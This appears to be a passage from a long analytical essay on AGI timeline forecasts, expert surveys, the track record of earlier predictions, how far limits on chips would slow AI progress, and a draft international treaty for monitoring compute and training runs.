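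The answer also depends on which discoveries count as landmarks. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, so Lindy's law would have given a median of 1985 for the next landmark. The next one on Alexander's list is modern deep learning, around 2010. The formula gave a 21% chance of a wait that long, so the miss doesn't refute it, but almost no history could refute predictions this broad. If Alexander had included backpropagation, a method of calculating gradients that researchers widely adopted after 1986, the median would have been off by only a year.

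A bigger problem is that the next paradigm may not lead to AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks several ideas are missing, and suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that important discoveries come at a constant average rate and that the median wait for each is nine years. The chance of at least one within six years is 37%, but the chance of at least two is 8%, and of at least three about 1%. The median wait is about 22 years for two discoveries and 35 for three. These waits would be shorter if researchers could look for all the missing ideas at once instead of needing each to find the next.

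Alexander regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. Discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones, but fields also attract more researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. In AI, the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace for a science, and AI systems may soon add to their number. His argument is reasonable for AI research as a whole, but less persuasive for a discovery that few of those researchers are looking for.

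He also expects only a short delay between the discovery and its full use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the data centres for the next method. The delay could still be long if Greenblatt is right that a new method would need years of engineering to become efficient.

People who doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI have given very different dates for its arrival. Byrnes has suggested roughly 5 to 25 years. The Lindy calculation for the transformer gives only a 38% chance of a date in that range, with a 36% chance of an earlier date and 26% of a later one, so Byrnes seems to consider that range more likely than the calculation implies.

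Benson-Tilsen gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40% to 45% in the roughly 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. By AGI he means a system that changes the world in the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. He wrote this before the results of 2025 and 2026, and he says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires, so finding the remaining ideas might take only a couple of decades. He would have put the median later if he had expected investment in AI to collapse, but he thought that unlikely because LLMs could already earn so much.

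He is also wary of arguments that AGI needs just one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or self-play. Researchers often produce a working example of the missing thing, and people then feel that no obstacles remain. But AlphaZero's self-play was much poorer than the kind found in evolution or among children. He says that bridges don't stay up merely because nobody can see a reason for them to fall. This is a good reply to people who infer a date from the lack of visible obstacles, but it doesn't apply to forecasts that extend a measured trend.

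In July 2026 Ord argued for considering a very broad range of dates. His median is 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world and at least double the pace of science, but his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He points out that AI systems have repeatedly mastered what looked like the last benchmark, and then people noticed another ability they lacked. There may be one more such ability, or ten. Companies also can't keep increasing their spending on compute at the recent rate. He adds that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s, we should suspect that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough. On this account, the yearly chance of AGI is high now and may fall later.

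### Combining the forecasts

A forecaster who is unsure whether current methods suffice can use both kinds of estimate. If *w* is the probability that they do,

P(AGI by 2032) = *w* × P(by 2032, if they suffice) + (1 − *w*) × P(by 2032, if they don't)

The following table is an illustration and not anyone's forecast. It assumes a 60% chance of AGI by 2032 if current methods suffice.

| Chance by 2032 if current methods don't suffice | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.8 |
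|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

If the chance of reaching AGI without current methods is 40%, the forecasts of a firm sceptic and a firm believer in those methods differ by only 12 percentage points. If it is 10%, they differ by 30. Lindy's law gives 40% for replacing the transformer and about 10% for replacing neural networks altogether. Requiring two successive discoveries also gives about 10%. So a person's forecast may depend less on whether they believe in LLMs than on how much they think is missing from current methods.

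Two people can also reach similar forecasts for opposite reasons. Someone with a *w* of 0.2 who expects a new paradigm soon gets 44%, and someone with a *w* of 0.8 who thinks a new paradigm would take decades gets 50%. They would still disagree about how AGI would arrive and what could delay it.

The formula also shows how much a forecaster should learn if 2032 ends without AGI. Someone who started with a *w* of 0.5 and the 10% figure should lower their probability that current methods suffice from 50% to about 31%. That is a real change of opinion but far from a refutation, since AGI had only a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 even if current methods suffice.

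### What surveys of experts asked

People who argue against the central view often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up" current AI approaches would achieve AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as one about LLMs, and Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs.

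The question covered all current approaches, so in one way it was broader than these reports suggest, but it was only about scaling them up. Someone who expects LLMs to become AGI after a few more improvements, like the addition of reinforcement learning, could answer "unlikely" and still hold the central view. The question also didn't cover when AGI might arrive or how soon researchers might find better methods.

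"Unlikely" also has no fixed meaning. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from late 2025, uses the survey as evidence against imminent AGI. One commenter replied that many of the 76% might still give scaling more than a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify work on the risks. Another commenter answered that people attach very different percentages to such words. Both are right, and the published result can't show which probabilities the respondents had in mind.

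According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part in the survey, of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group. About a fifth were students. Participants could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. The 76% is therefore probably a share of fewer than the 475 people mentioned in press reports.

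RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of the survey's respondents considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI. AAAI found that about 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit symbols and rules. This is close to Marcus's position. It gives little support to the irrelevance view, because a system that is half neural network would still draw heavily on current methods.

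Surveys that do ask for dates get later ones than the AI Futures Project gives. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Combining the experts' two answers gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. But the definition was demanding, since AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating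 progress.

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest such survey in late 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers ought to be close together, but they are 69 years apart. A year earlier, the answer to the first question had been 2060. Most AI researchers don't forecast for a living, and these results suggest that their dates depend heavily on the question's wording and on recent news.

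### How earlier predictions turned out

Supporters of the central view have made more dated predictions than their critics, so they also have more visible failures. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. The essay on the AI bubble points out that the industry as a whole came nowhere close, and that Amodei later defended the prediction by saying it was true of many teams at Anthropic and some of its customers. According to Anthropic's own figure in *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The prediction was too early and covered too many companies, but someone who had ignored it would have been more surprised by what followed at Anthropic. Fortune also quoted Amodei as saying that AGI could come as early as 2026, which is hard to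 score because "could" is compatible with almost any outcome.

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it describes events month by month. AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that the scenario's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when its writers began, and that they chose to be specific even where any single detail was unlikely to come true. By the AI Futures Project's own assessment, progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

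The authors think the scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate. They did worse on politics and security. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which does not appear to have happened. It also gave its fictional leading company enough security to keep out criminal groups and hostile insiders. The authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached that level, because neither is yet secure against AI agents. The authors are grading their own work and have dropped some older predictions from the comparison. Even so, few scenarios written in early 2025 would look this close to events 18 months later.

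Forecasts have moved in both directions since then. The essay on the bubble compares people who expect AGI soon to Elon Musk, who has said about seven times that fully self-driving cars would arrive the following year. One of its examples is the Metaculus forecast for AGI, which moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. The author jokes that if the median keeps slipping three years every year, it will be 2057 by 2033. But the slipping had stopped by July 2026, when the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. The AI Futures Project had also shortened its forecasts by then. Lifland's experience is more useful than either pattern. In 2025 his model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030 because he distrusted the model, and he now thinks 2030 was the better forecast.

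Critics of LLMs have more often predicted what LLMs will never do. In early 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that pushing a table moves the object on it. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year. His wider claim, that scaling LLMs won't lead to human-level AI, has no deadline and remains untested. The essay on the bubble claimed in December 2025 that AI could do little of practical or financial value for businesses. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's observation that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year. The essay's main forecast was that the bubble would burst in anywhere from six months to three years or more.

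Marcus is an exception, because in 2022 he listed five things that he expected no AI system to do by 2029, and offered to bet on them. They included reliably answering questions about a novel, working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. He would lose if AI managed three of the five. AI now looks much closer to answering the questions and writing the code than to working as a cook.

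The record therefore supports people who expected rapid progress on well-defined work, though that progress usually came a little later than they predicted. It is much weaker evidence about the irrelevance view, because Benson-Tilsen gave AGI only a small chance before the mid-2030s, and Byrnes can accept every new benchmark result so long as no LLM learns in the way he thinks matters.

### The warning each view leads us to expect

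If the central view is right, there should be years of warning signs before AGI, though people might dispute what they meant. AI systems would take over more and more paid work, starting with programming, and their developers' revenue would keep rising as they did. The AI Futures Project's revenue method relies on this connection. There would also be frightening demonstrations, because a system with most of the abilities of AGI can do a good deal of damage.

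The LessWrong participant who doubted that a research restriction would much slow the core work leading to AGI described a different kind of warning sign. Under such a restriction, the public would see no large new productivity gains or alarming demonstrations. But people who deeply understood related fields, such as cognitive science and the theory of algorithms, might be able to tell that researchers were acquiring most of the understanding AGI requires.

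Without such a restriction, LLMs would keep improving even if the irrelevance view were right. They would produce many economic effects and alarming demonstrations without ever becoming AGI. A government could spend years reacting to these and learn nothing about how close the other kind of research was to succeeding. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence would follow within two years of the new method's first impressive result, the government would have very little time to notice that this result differed from the LLM demonstrations.

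Specialists may not give reliable warning either. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and few of its readers foresaw a general-purpose chatbot. Specialists could also raise false alarms, because researchers often announce promising theories of learning and nearly all of them lead nowhere. The best specialist warning would probably be a small experiment with a surprising result, such as a program that starts without human text and works out a difficult subject for itself using very little compute. Supporters of the central view would not expect such a result soon.

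Many of the signs people watch for, such as higher benchmark scores, more revenue and even a fully automated programming department, don't help decide between the views. What happens after an Automated Coder exists would be more informative. If the central view is right, AI systems should soon get better at choosing research directions and designing evaluations, where METR still found them weak, and progress should speed up further. If companies have had an Automated Coder for two or three years and still need people to decide what is worth trying, the irrelevance and intermediate views would both become more plausible.

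Companies could also test now whether an AI system learns on the job, by letting it work in one department for six months and then comparing it with a fresh copy that receives all of its notes. If the experienced system does much better, and its advantage keeps growing with time, it has learned something that it couldn't write down. If that system is an LLM with a modest change to its design, the result would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. His view would gain support if the system had a very different design and needed far fewer chips, and such a system would probably come from a laboratory that few people were watching.

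## How much a limit on chips would slow progress

Forecasts that extend a trend assume that AI companies will keep getting more chips. If governments let companies keep using the chips they had but stopped them from adding more, progress would slow for two reasons. Companies could no longer make each year's training runs much larger than the last. They would also find better methods more slowly, because they would have to test their ideas on a fixed stock of hardware. The size of this second effect is much less certain, and most of the disagreement about chip limits depends on it.

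### Larger runs and more experiments

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Together, these increase effective compute 10- to 30-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, larger runs account for 47% to 70% of that growth. Freezing training compute would therefore cut the growth by roughly half or more, even if researchers kept improving methods at the same rate.

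The freeze would take a while to affect training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that companies can keep enlarging their runs for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of the compute they have. If a company used a tenth of its research compute for training, it could raise that share to half. This would make its runs five times larger, which is about a year's normal growth, but the company would have to cut its experiments by 44%.

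Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combined both effects in a simple model. If *Y* is the time horizon, *C* training compute and *E* experiment compute, then in the long run

growth in *Y* = γ × (growth in *C* + *r* × growth in *E*)

where γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and *r* how strongly better methods respond to experiments. If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of the horizon. When they allow for research staff as well, the reduction is about 45%. The relation is linear, so a complete stop would eventually reduce the growth by about 90%, and the rest would come from hiring.

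They checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but hardly in method. The horizon rose with training compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened slightly at the top, and if the flattening is real, a slowdown in compute would delay progress more than their main forecast suggests. They also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Tasks that take a person a month then come within reach in 2033 instead of 2029. A government limit would therefore delay progress less than a comparison with the past trend implies, because companies may run into limits of their own.

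The model assumes that progress depends on compute and hardly at all on the amount of research labour, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration. METR's findings at Anthropic cast some doubt on this assumption, because the pace of progress there doubled and faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Progress now seems able to speed up without a matching increase in chips, although AI systems that do research need chips to run on.

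### Improvements that pay off only at scale

How long a limit on chips remains useful depends on how fast methods improve while it is in force. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only eight in about two to nine years. But researchers measured these rates while compute was growing very quickly, and the rates may not continue without that growth.

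*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to doubt that better algorithms would make up for a limit on chips. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions produced this gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

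They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million weights. The transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the scale of 2023 training runs gives a factor of 352. They also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked the later refinements, and found that those refinements help about equally at every size.

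One other improvement depended on scale. In 2020 researchers had recommended spending extra compute mostly on more weights, and in 2022 others showed that weights and data should grow together. This was worth about 3.7 times by 2023. The full reconstruction is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

where 2.6 covers everything that doesn't depend on scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods improved by perhaps 20 times over the whole period, which is less than hardware improves in ten years under Moore's law.

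If this is right, much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from old inventions that help more as compute grows. Measured against an LSTM, a series of ever-larger transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency each year even if nobody invents anything. That gain would end immediately if compute stopped growing.

The factor of 352 is extrapolated from very small networks and is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The reconstruction also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, most improvements in data, and everything since 2023.

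Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps small models little but big models a lot, and compute-independent if it helps both about equally. From published results, the team estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by 20 to 50 times, and that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's weights for each token, reduced it by 7 to 11 times. They classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances had much smaller effects. For example, a better way to represent each token's position reduced the compute needed by 1.7 times. Josephson, a member of the team, put the compute-dependent share of all gains at perhaps 99%.

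Their experiments support the classification only weakly. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million weights and added several advances to each. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of 3.5 times in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger, though such advances are supposed to help equally at every size. Two compute-dependent advances made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly unchanged. The better result in the larger model fits the classification, but neither advance helped at the sizes the team had the resources to train.

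Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the hardware and total FLOP used to develop 36 innovations in the training of Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap on total FLOP equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, he did not weight the innovations by their value, and the half that a cap would have prevented could account for most of the gains. Among innovations that took significant resources, the resources required have also doubled every year, so a fixed cap would exclude more of them over time.

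The transformer illustrates these findings. By the Chicago team's figures, the larger model in the 2017 paper took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, which a single H100 could now do in about 16 hours. Eight H100s could repeat the run more than 4,000 times in a year. The transformer was already far better than its rivals at that size, so researchers under a strict cap could have discovered it, but they would have missed most of its eventual benefit. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some inventions, unlike the transformer, which is their main example, may look useless until someone tries them at scale, and a cap would hide those completely.

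Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, has a related objection to the Chicago team's work. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and notes that methods kept improving even as runs at the largest scale became rarer. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a good reason to doubt that a software breakthrough will come from a laptop, but the companies would still have all the machines they need for experiments of that size if their stock of chips stopped growing.

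### What happens if compute stops growing

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft bill that would ban building new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. In an online discussion of the bill, one participant guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware, so AI would advance at about a quarter of its normal speed without that growth. One of the developers of the AI Futures Model then ran the model to check this guess.

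The model follows the approach of two earlier models that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. Experiment compute and labour produce research effort, which improves software. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute. The developer used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings and stopped the growth of both experiment and training compute at two different dates.

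| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Wait after the halt | Wait without a halt | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | | | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | About 12 years | About 3 years | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 4 years |

The developer also explained the first halt with simpler arithmetic. Interviews and surveys had suggested that ten times more experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. Experiment compute now triples each year, and the project expects this to slow to a doubling by 2030. Research effort therefore grows by 1.3 to 1.55 times a year because of compute. More staff adds another 1.1 to 1.2 times. With 1.4 and 1.15 as middling values, the share that comes from compute is

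ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 70%

After a halt, research effort grows at only 30% of its former rate. The effect on software is gradual. On the day after the halt, a company has the same chips and the same staff as the day before, so it makes progress at the same speed. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Before the halt, research effort grew fast enough to compensate for this, and afterwards it no longer does. If software had been improving steadily until then, its speed *t* years after the halt, as a fraction of the old speed, would be

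*s* = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × *e*^(−0.143*t*))

This gives 76% after one year, 55% after three, 43% after six and 34% after twelve. The average over twelve years is 49%, which agrees with the developer's own estimate of about half. Training compute normally contributes roughly half of all progress, but contributes nothing after the halt. The other half continues at about half its normal speed, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of the normal rate and takes twelve years to cover what would have taken three.

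The later halt does much less because it stops further growth but takes no chips away. In the two extra years before a 2029 halt, companies would have multiplied their experiment compute by four to nine. Only 1.2 years of normal progress would remain before the Automated Coder, so the milestone would arrive before software research had slowed much. The simple formula gives a wait of about 3.5 years for the later halt and 14 for the earlier one, while the full model gives 2.2 and 12. The formula's waits are probably longer because it ignores AI systems' own contribution to research, which would be larger by 2029.

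The nine-year delay looks optimistic. The run put the Automated Coder in 2030, but Kokotajlo's median is now mid-2028. A halt at the start of 2027 would come about a year and a half before that, so the 2029 row is the better guide, and the delay would be more like one to three years. The estimate that ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort is also a matter of judgement. Compute's share of the growth would be about half if the multiplier were 1.5, and about four-fifths if it were five.

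A temporary halt would slow progress less than a lasting limit. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* argues that freezing construction for a year might delay the most advanced AI by only months, because companies would do better research with the chips they already had. If growth resumes at its old rate after a year, compute is one year behind where it would have been, so the delay can hardly exceed a year, and it will be shorter if software keeps improving in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes American and Chinese action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but it is a recommended plan written as a story, so its ten-year delay is not independent evidence of what a chip limit would do.

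### The same limit under the irrelevance view

The 70% share describes research on LLMs, so someone who thinks that AGI will come from a small, undiscovered learning program would not use it. If the important research consists of thinking, reading neuroscience and testing toy models, compute contributes almost nothing to its growth, and a halt would barely slow it. Only the visible products, such as chatbots and coding agents, would improve much more slowly.

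Even a severe cap might not change this. Byrnes expects training to take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which eight H100s could do in about ten weeks. So the cap that would have blocked half of Barnett's innovations would allow Byrnes's entire training run. *The Closing Window* accepts that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Byrnes thinks one would be enough soon after researchers understood the method.

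Some people who expect a new method still think it would benefit from more hardware. One participant in a related discussion argued that nearly anything that runs on a computer would gain from cheap GPUs, even if GPUs were poorly suited to it. Greenblatt expects a new method to be very inefficient at first, which also suggests that more hardware would help. But the leading companies already have enough chips for a training run of the size he has in mind, so halting growth in the number of chips would not prevent one. To do that, governments would have to limit the size of runs on existing machines or take some of the chips away.

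### Would a limit push researchers towards new methods?

A commenter who thinks LLMs probably won't lead to AGI worried that a limit on compute might bring AGI sooner. If he is right about LLMs, companies are now putting enormous sums and much of a generation's talent into the wrong approach. A limit might make them look for another while they still had the money and staff to pursue it. On balance, he still favoured obstructing LLMs.

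Researchers might respond to a limit on chips by changing direction. Sanderson and colleagues expect that if hardware or data stopped growing, research would turn towards advances that don't depend on compute. DeepSeek, the usual example, shows that scarcity encourages efficiency, but not that it leads to a new paradigm. Under American export controls, the company trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 2.8 million GPU hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on better chips for a comparable model. DeepSeek did this by improving the transformer, and its most valuable techniques were ones that work best at scale. The company's head has also said that bans on advanced chips were its real problem.

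Another participant argued that a change of direction would only partly make up for lost compute. Researchers today may choose work that yields less insight per chip but more per month. With fewer chips they would choose differently, but they could already make that choice today, so they would probably still be slower than they are now. This argument is convincing for better LLMs, the goal companies are pursuing, but it doesn't apply to a goal they are neglecting. If few people are looking for a different learning program, moving even a modest number of staff to that search could speed it up.

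It is unclear how much a limit on chips would speed up work on new learning programs. If the number of people working on them tripled, and extra labour brought returns as weak as the AI Futures developer assumes for LLM research, research effort would rise by only about 30%. The returns could be better because the field has so few people, or worse if progress depends on a handful of unusual thinkers. A strict limit might also shrink AI research as a whole. LLMs attract people and money to the field, and some of these reach other approaches. Investors might also avoid all AGI research if governments showed they were prepared to stop it. The commenter said he didn't know which effect was larger, and nobody seems to have measured either.

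### Would the search itself need large machines?

A limit might also delay a new paradigm even if the finished method needed very little compute. One commenter who expects brain-like AGI thinks the fastest way to find it is to combine current models with automated searches through possible designs. Such a search needs a lot of computing power, so he hopes a limit would delay the discovery by a couple of years, but he does not expect a ten-year delay.

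Automated search favours whoever has the most chips. Sanderson and colleagues note that advances which show their value in small models are easy to test, and therefore easy to search for automatically, and that large companies can test far more of them. But a halt in growth would hardly restrict these tests. If each one took 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly half the compute of the transformer run described above, a company with 100,000 H100s could already run about 350,000 a day, though people or programs would still have to think of that many ideas worth testing.

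The halt would therefore affect the search mainly by limiting the quality and number of the AI systems that propose ideas, since these systems need chips too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute, the compute used to run AI researchers, and human labour as separate bottlenecks, any of which could hold back better methods. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how far labour can replace compute in AI research. In its basic model the two are strong substitutes, so a large workforce of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When the model accounts for the growing size of experiments at leading companies, the estimate falls to about zero, so extra researchers are of almost no use without more compute.

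These opposite results come from limited data, but they suggest that the answer depends on the kind of research. Work on LLMs needs ever-larger experiments, so the estimate near zero may fit it better. If a toy model is enough to show that a new learning program works, labour can replace compute much more easily, and many capable AI systems working as researchers might find such a program on today's chips. A halt could then delay the discovery only by keeping AI systems from becoming capable enough to do that work. The delay could be substantial if such systems are still several years away. But if the models of late 2026 are already nearly good enough, stopping the growth of compute would come too late to matter much, and only reducing the compute available to them would slow the search.

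## How a non-proliferation regime monitors chips and training

A government that wants to limit the compute available to AI developers has to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. If it restricts its own developers, it will also want proof that rival countries are restricting theirs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote the most detailed plan for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full draft treaty with definitions, deadlines and numbers. Scher and colleagues call the numbers best guesses and accept that governments don't yet want such a treaty.

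The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible to keep anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely, which might take decades. At first, these two would be the only members of the coalition's Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily tracking and checking. Companies would still own their chips and could keep selling access to AI systems they had already trained.

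### Limits on training

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that exist when the agreement begins. Many of those models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download some of them. The coalition couldn't stop people from running a model they had downloaded, but it might stop them from greatly improving it.

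These limits are low. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the ban allows, and even DeepSeek-V3, which its developers trained cheaply, took about three times as much. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and partly because better methods will keep increasing what developers can do with 10²⁴ FLOP. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. As a precedent for setting a limit below current practice, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

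A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to agree in writing before the run could start. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. It could also grant exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

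### Finding the chips

Training limits are ineffective if developers can train in secret, so the draft also requires states to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed the threshold by accident.

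The number 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater would use low-precision arithmetic and run the chips at half their peak speed. This gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, which is realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The table shows the same calculation for other cluster sizes, with the date by which the authors expect the coalition to have registered clusters of each size.

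| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The schedule roughly follows the time a cluster would need to reach the limit. It doesn't quite match the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, including the smallest. That deadline seems too optimistic, because small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and a site of that size has an electrical substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The proposal also includes visits to aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. Sixteen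 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find those, the coalition would have to rely on sales records, compulsory declarations, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers.

Chips that have already left the official supply chain are a bigger problem. One estimate is that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. It would be hard to hide 100,000 chips in one building, but sales records won't show where smuggled chips went. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that governments might also build up secret stocks once they expect an agreement.

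The 16-chip rule protects the limit on further training less well than it protects the main ban. Sixteen H100s could do 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, so a small group could break this limit without declaring anything. As downloadable models get stronger, someone who starts from one has less work left to do.

### Production, use and inspection

New chips are easier to follow than old ones because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members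 could normally sell chips to one another but not to countries outside the agreement. The Executive Council would have to approve every sale of chip-making machines, because a country could use them for many years after leaving the agreement. China is building its own supply chain, so following new chips could become harder.

In a declared data centre, inspectors would need to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They could use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the operator's records. They could check parts of those records by rerunning some of the recorded work. Training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also insist on slow connections. If no method gave enough certainty, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Later chips could report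 their own use, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions of this technology to take another two to five years to develop.

The two leading powers would do much of the inspecting themselves. Each would gather its own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learned. Any member could also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such visits a year.

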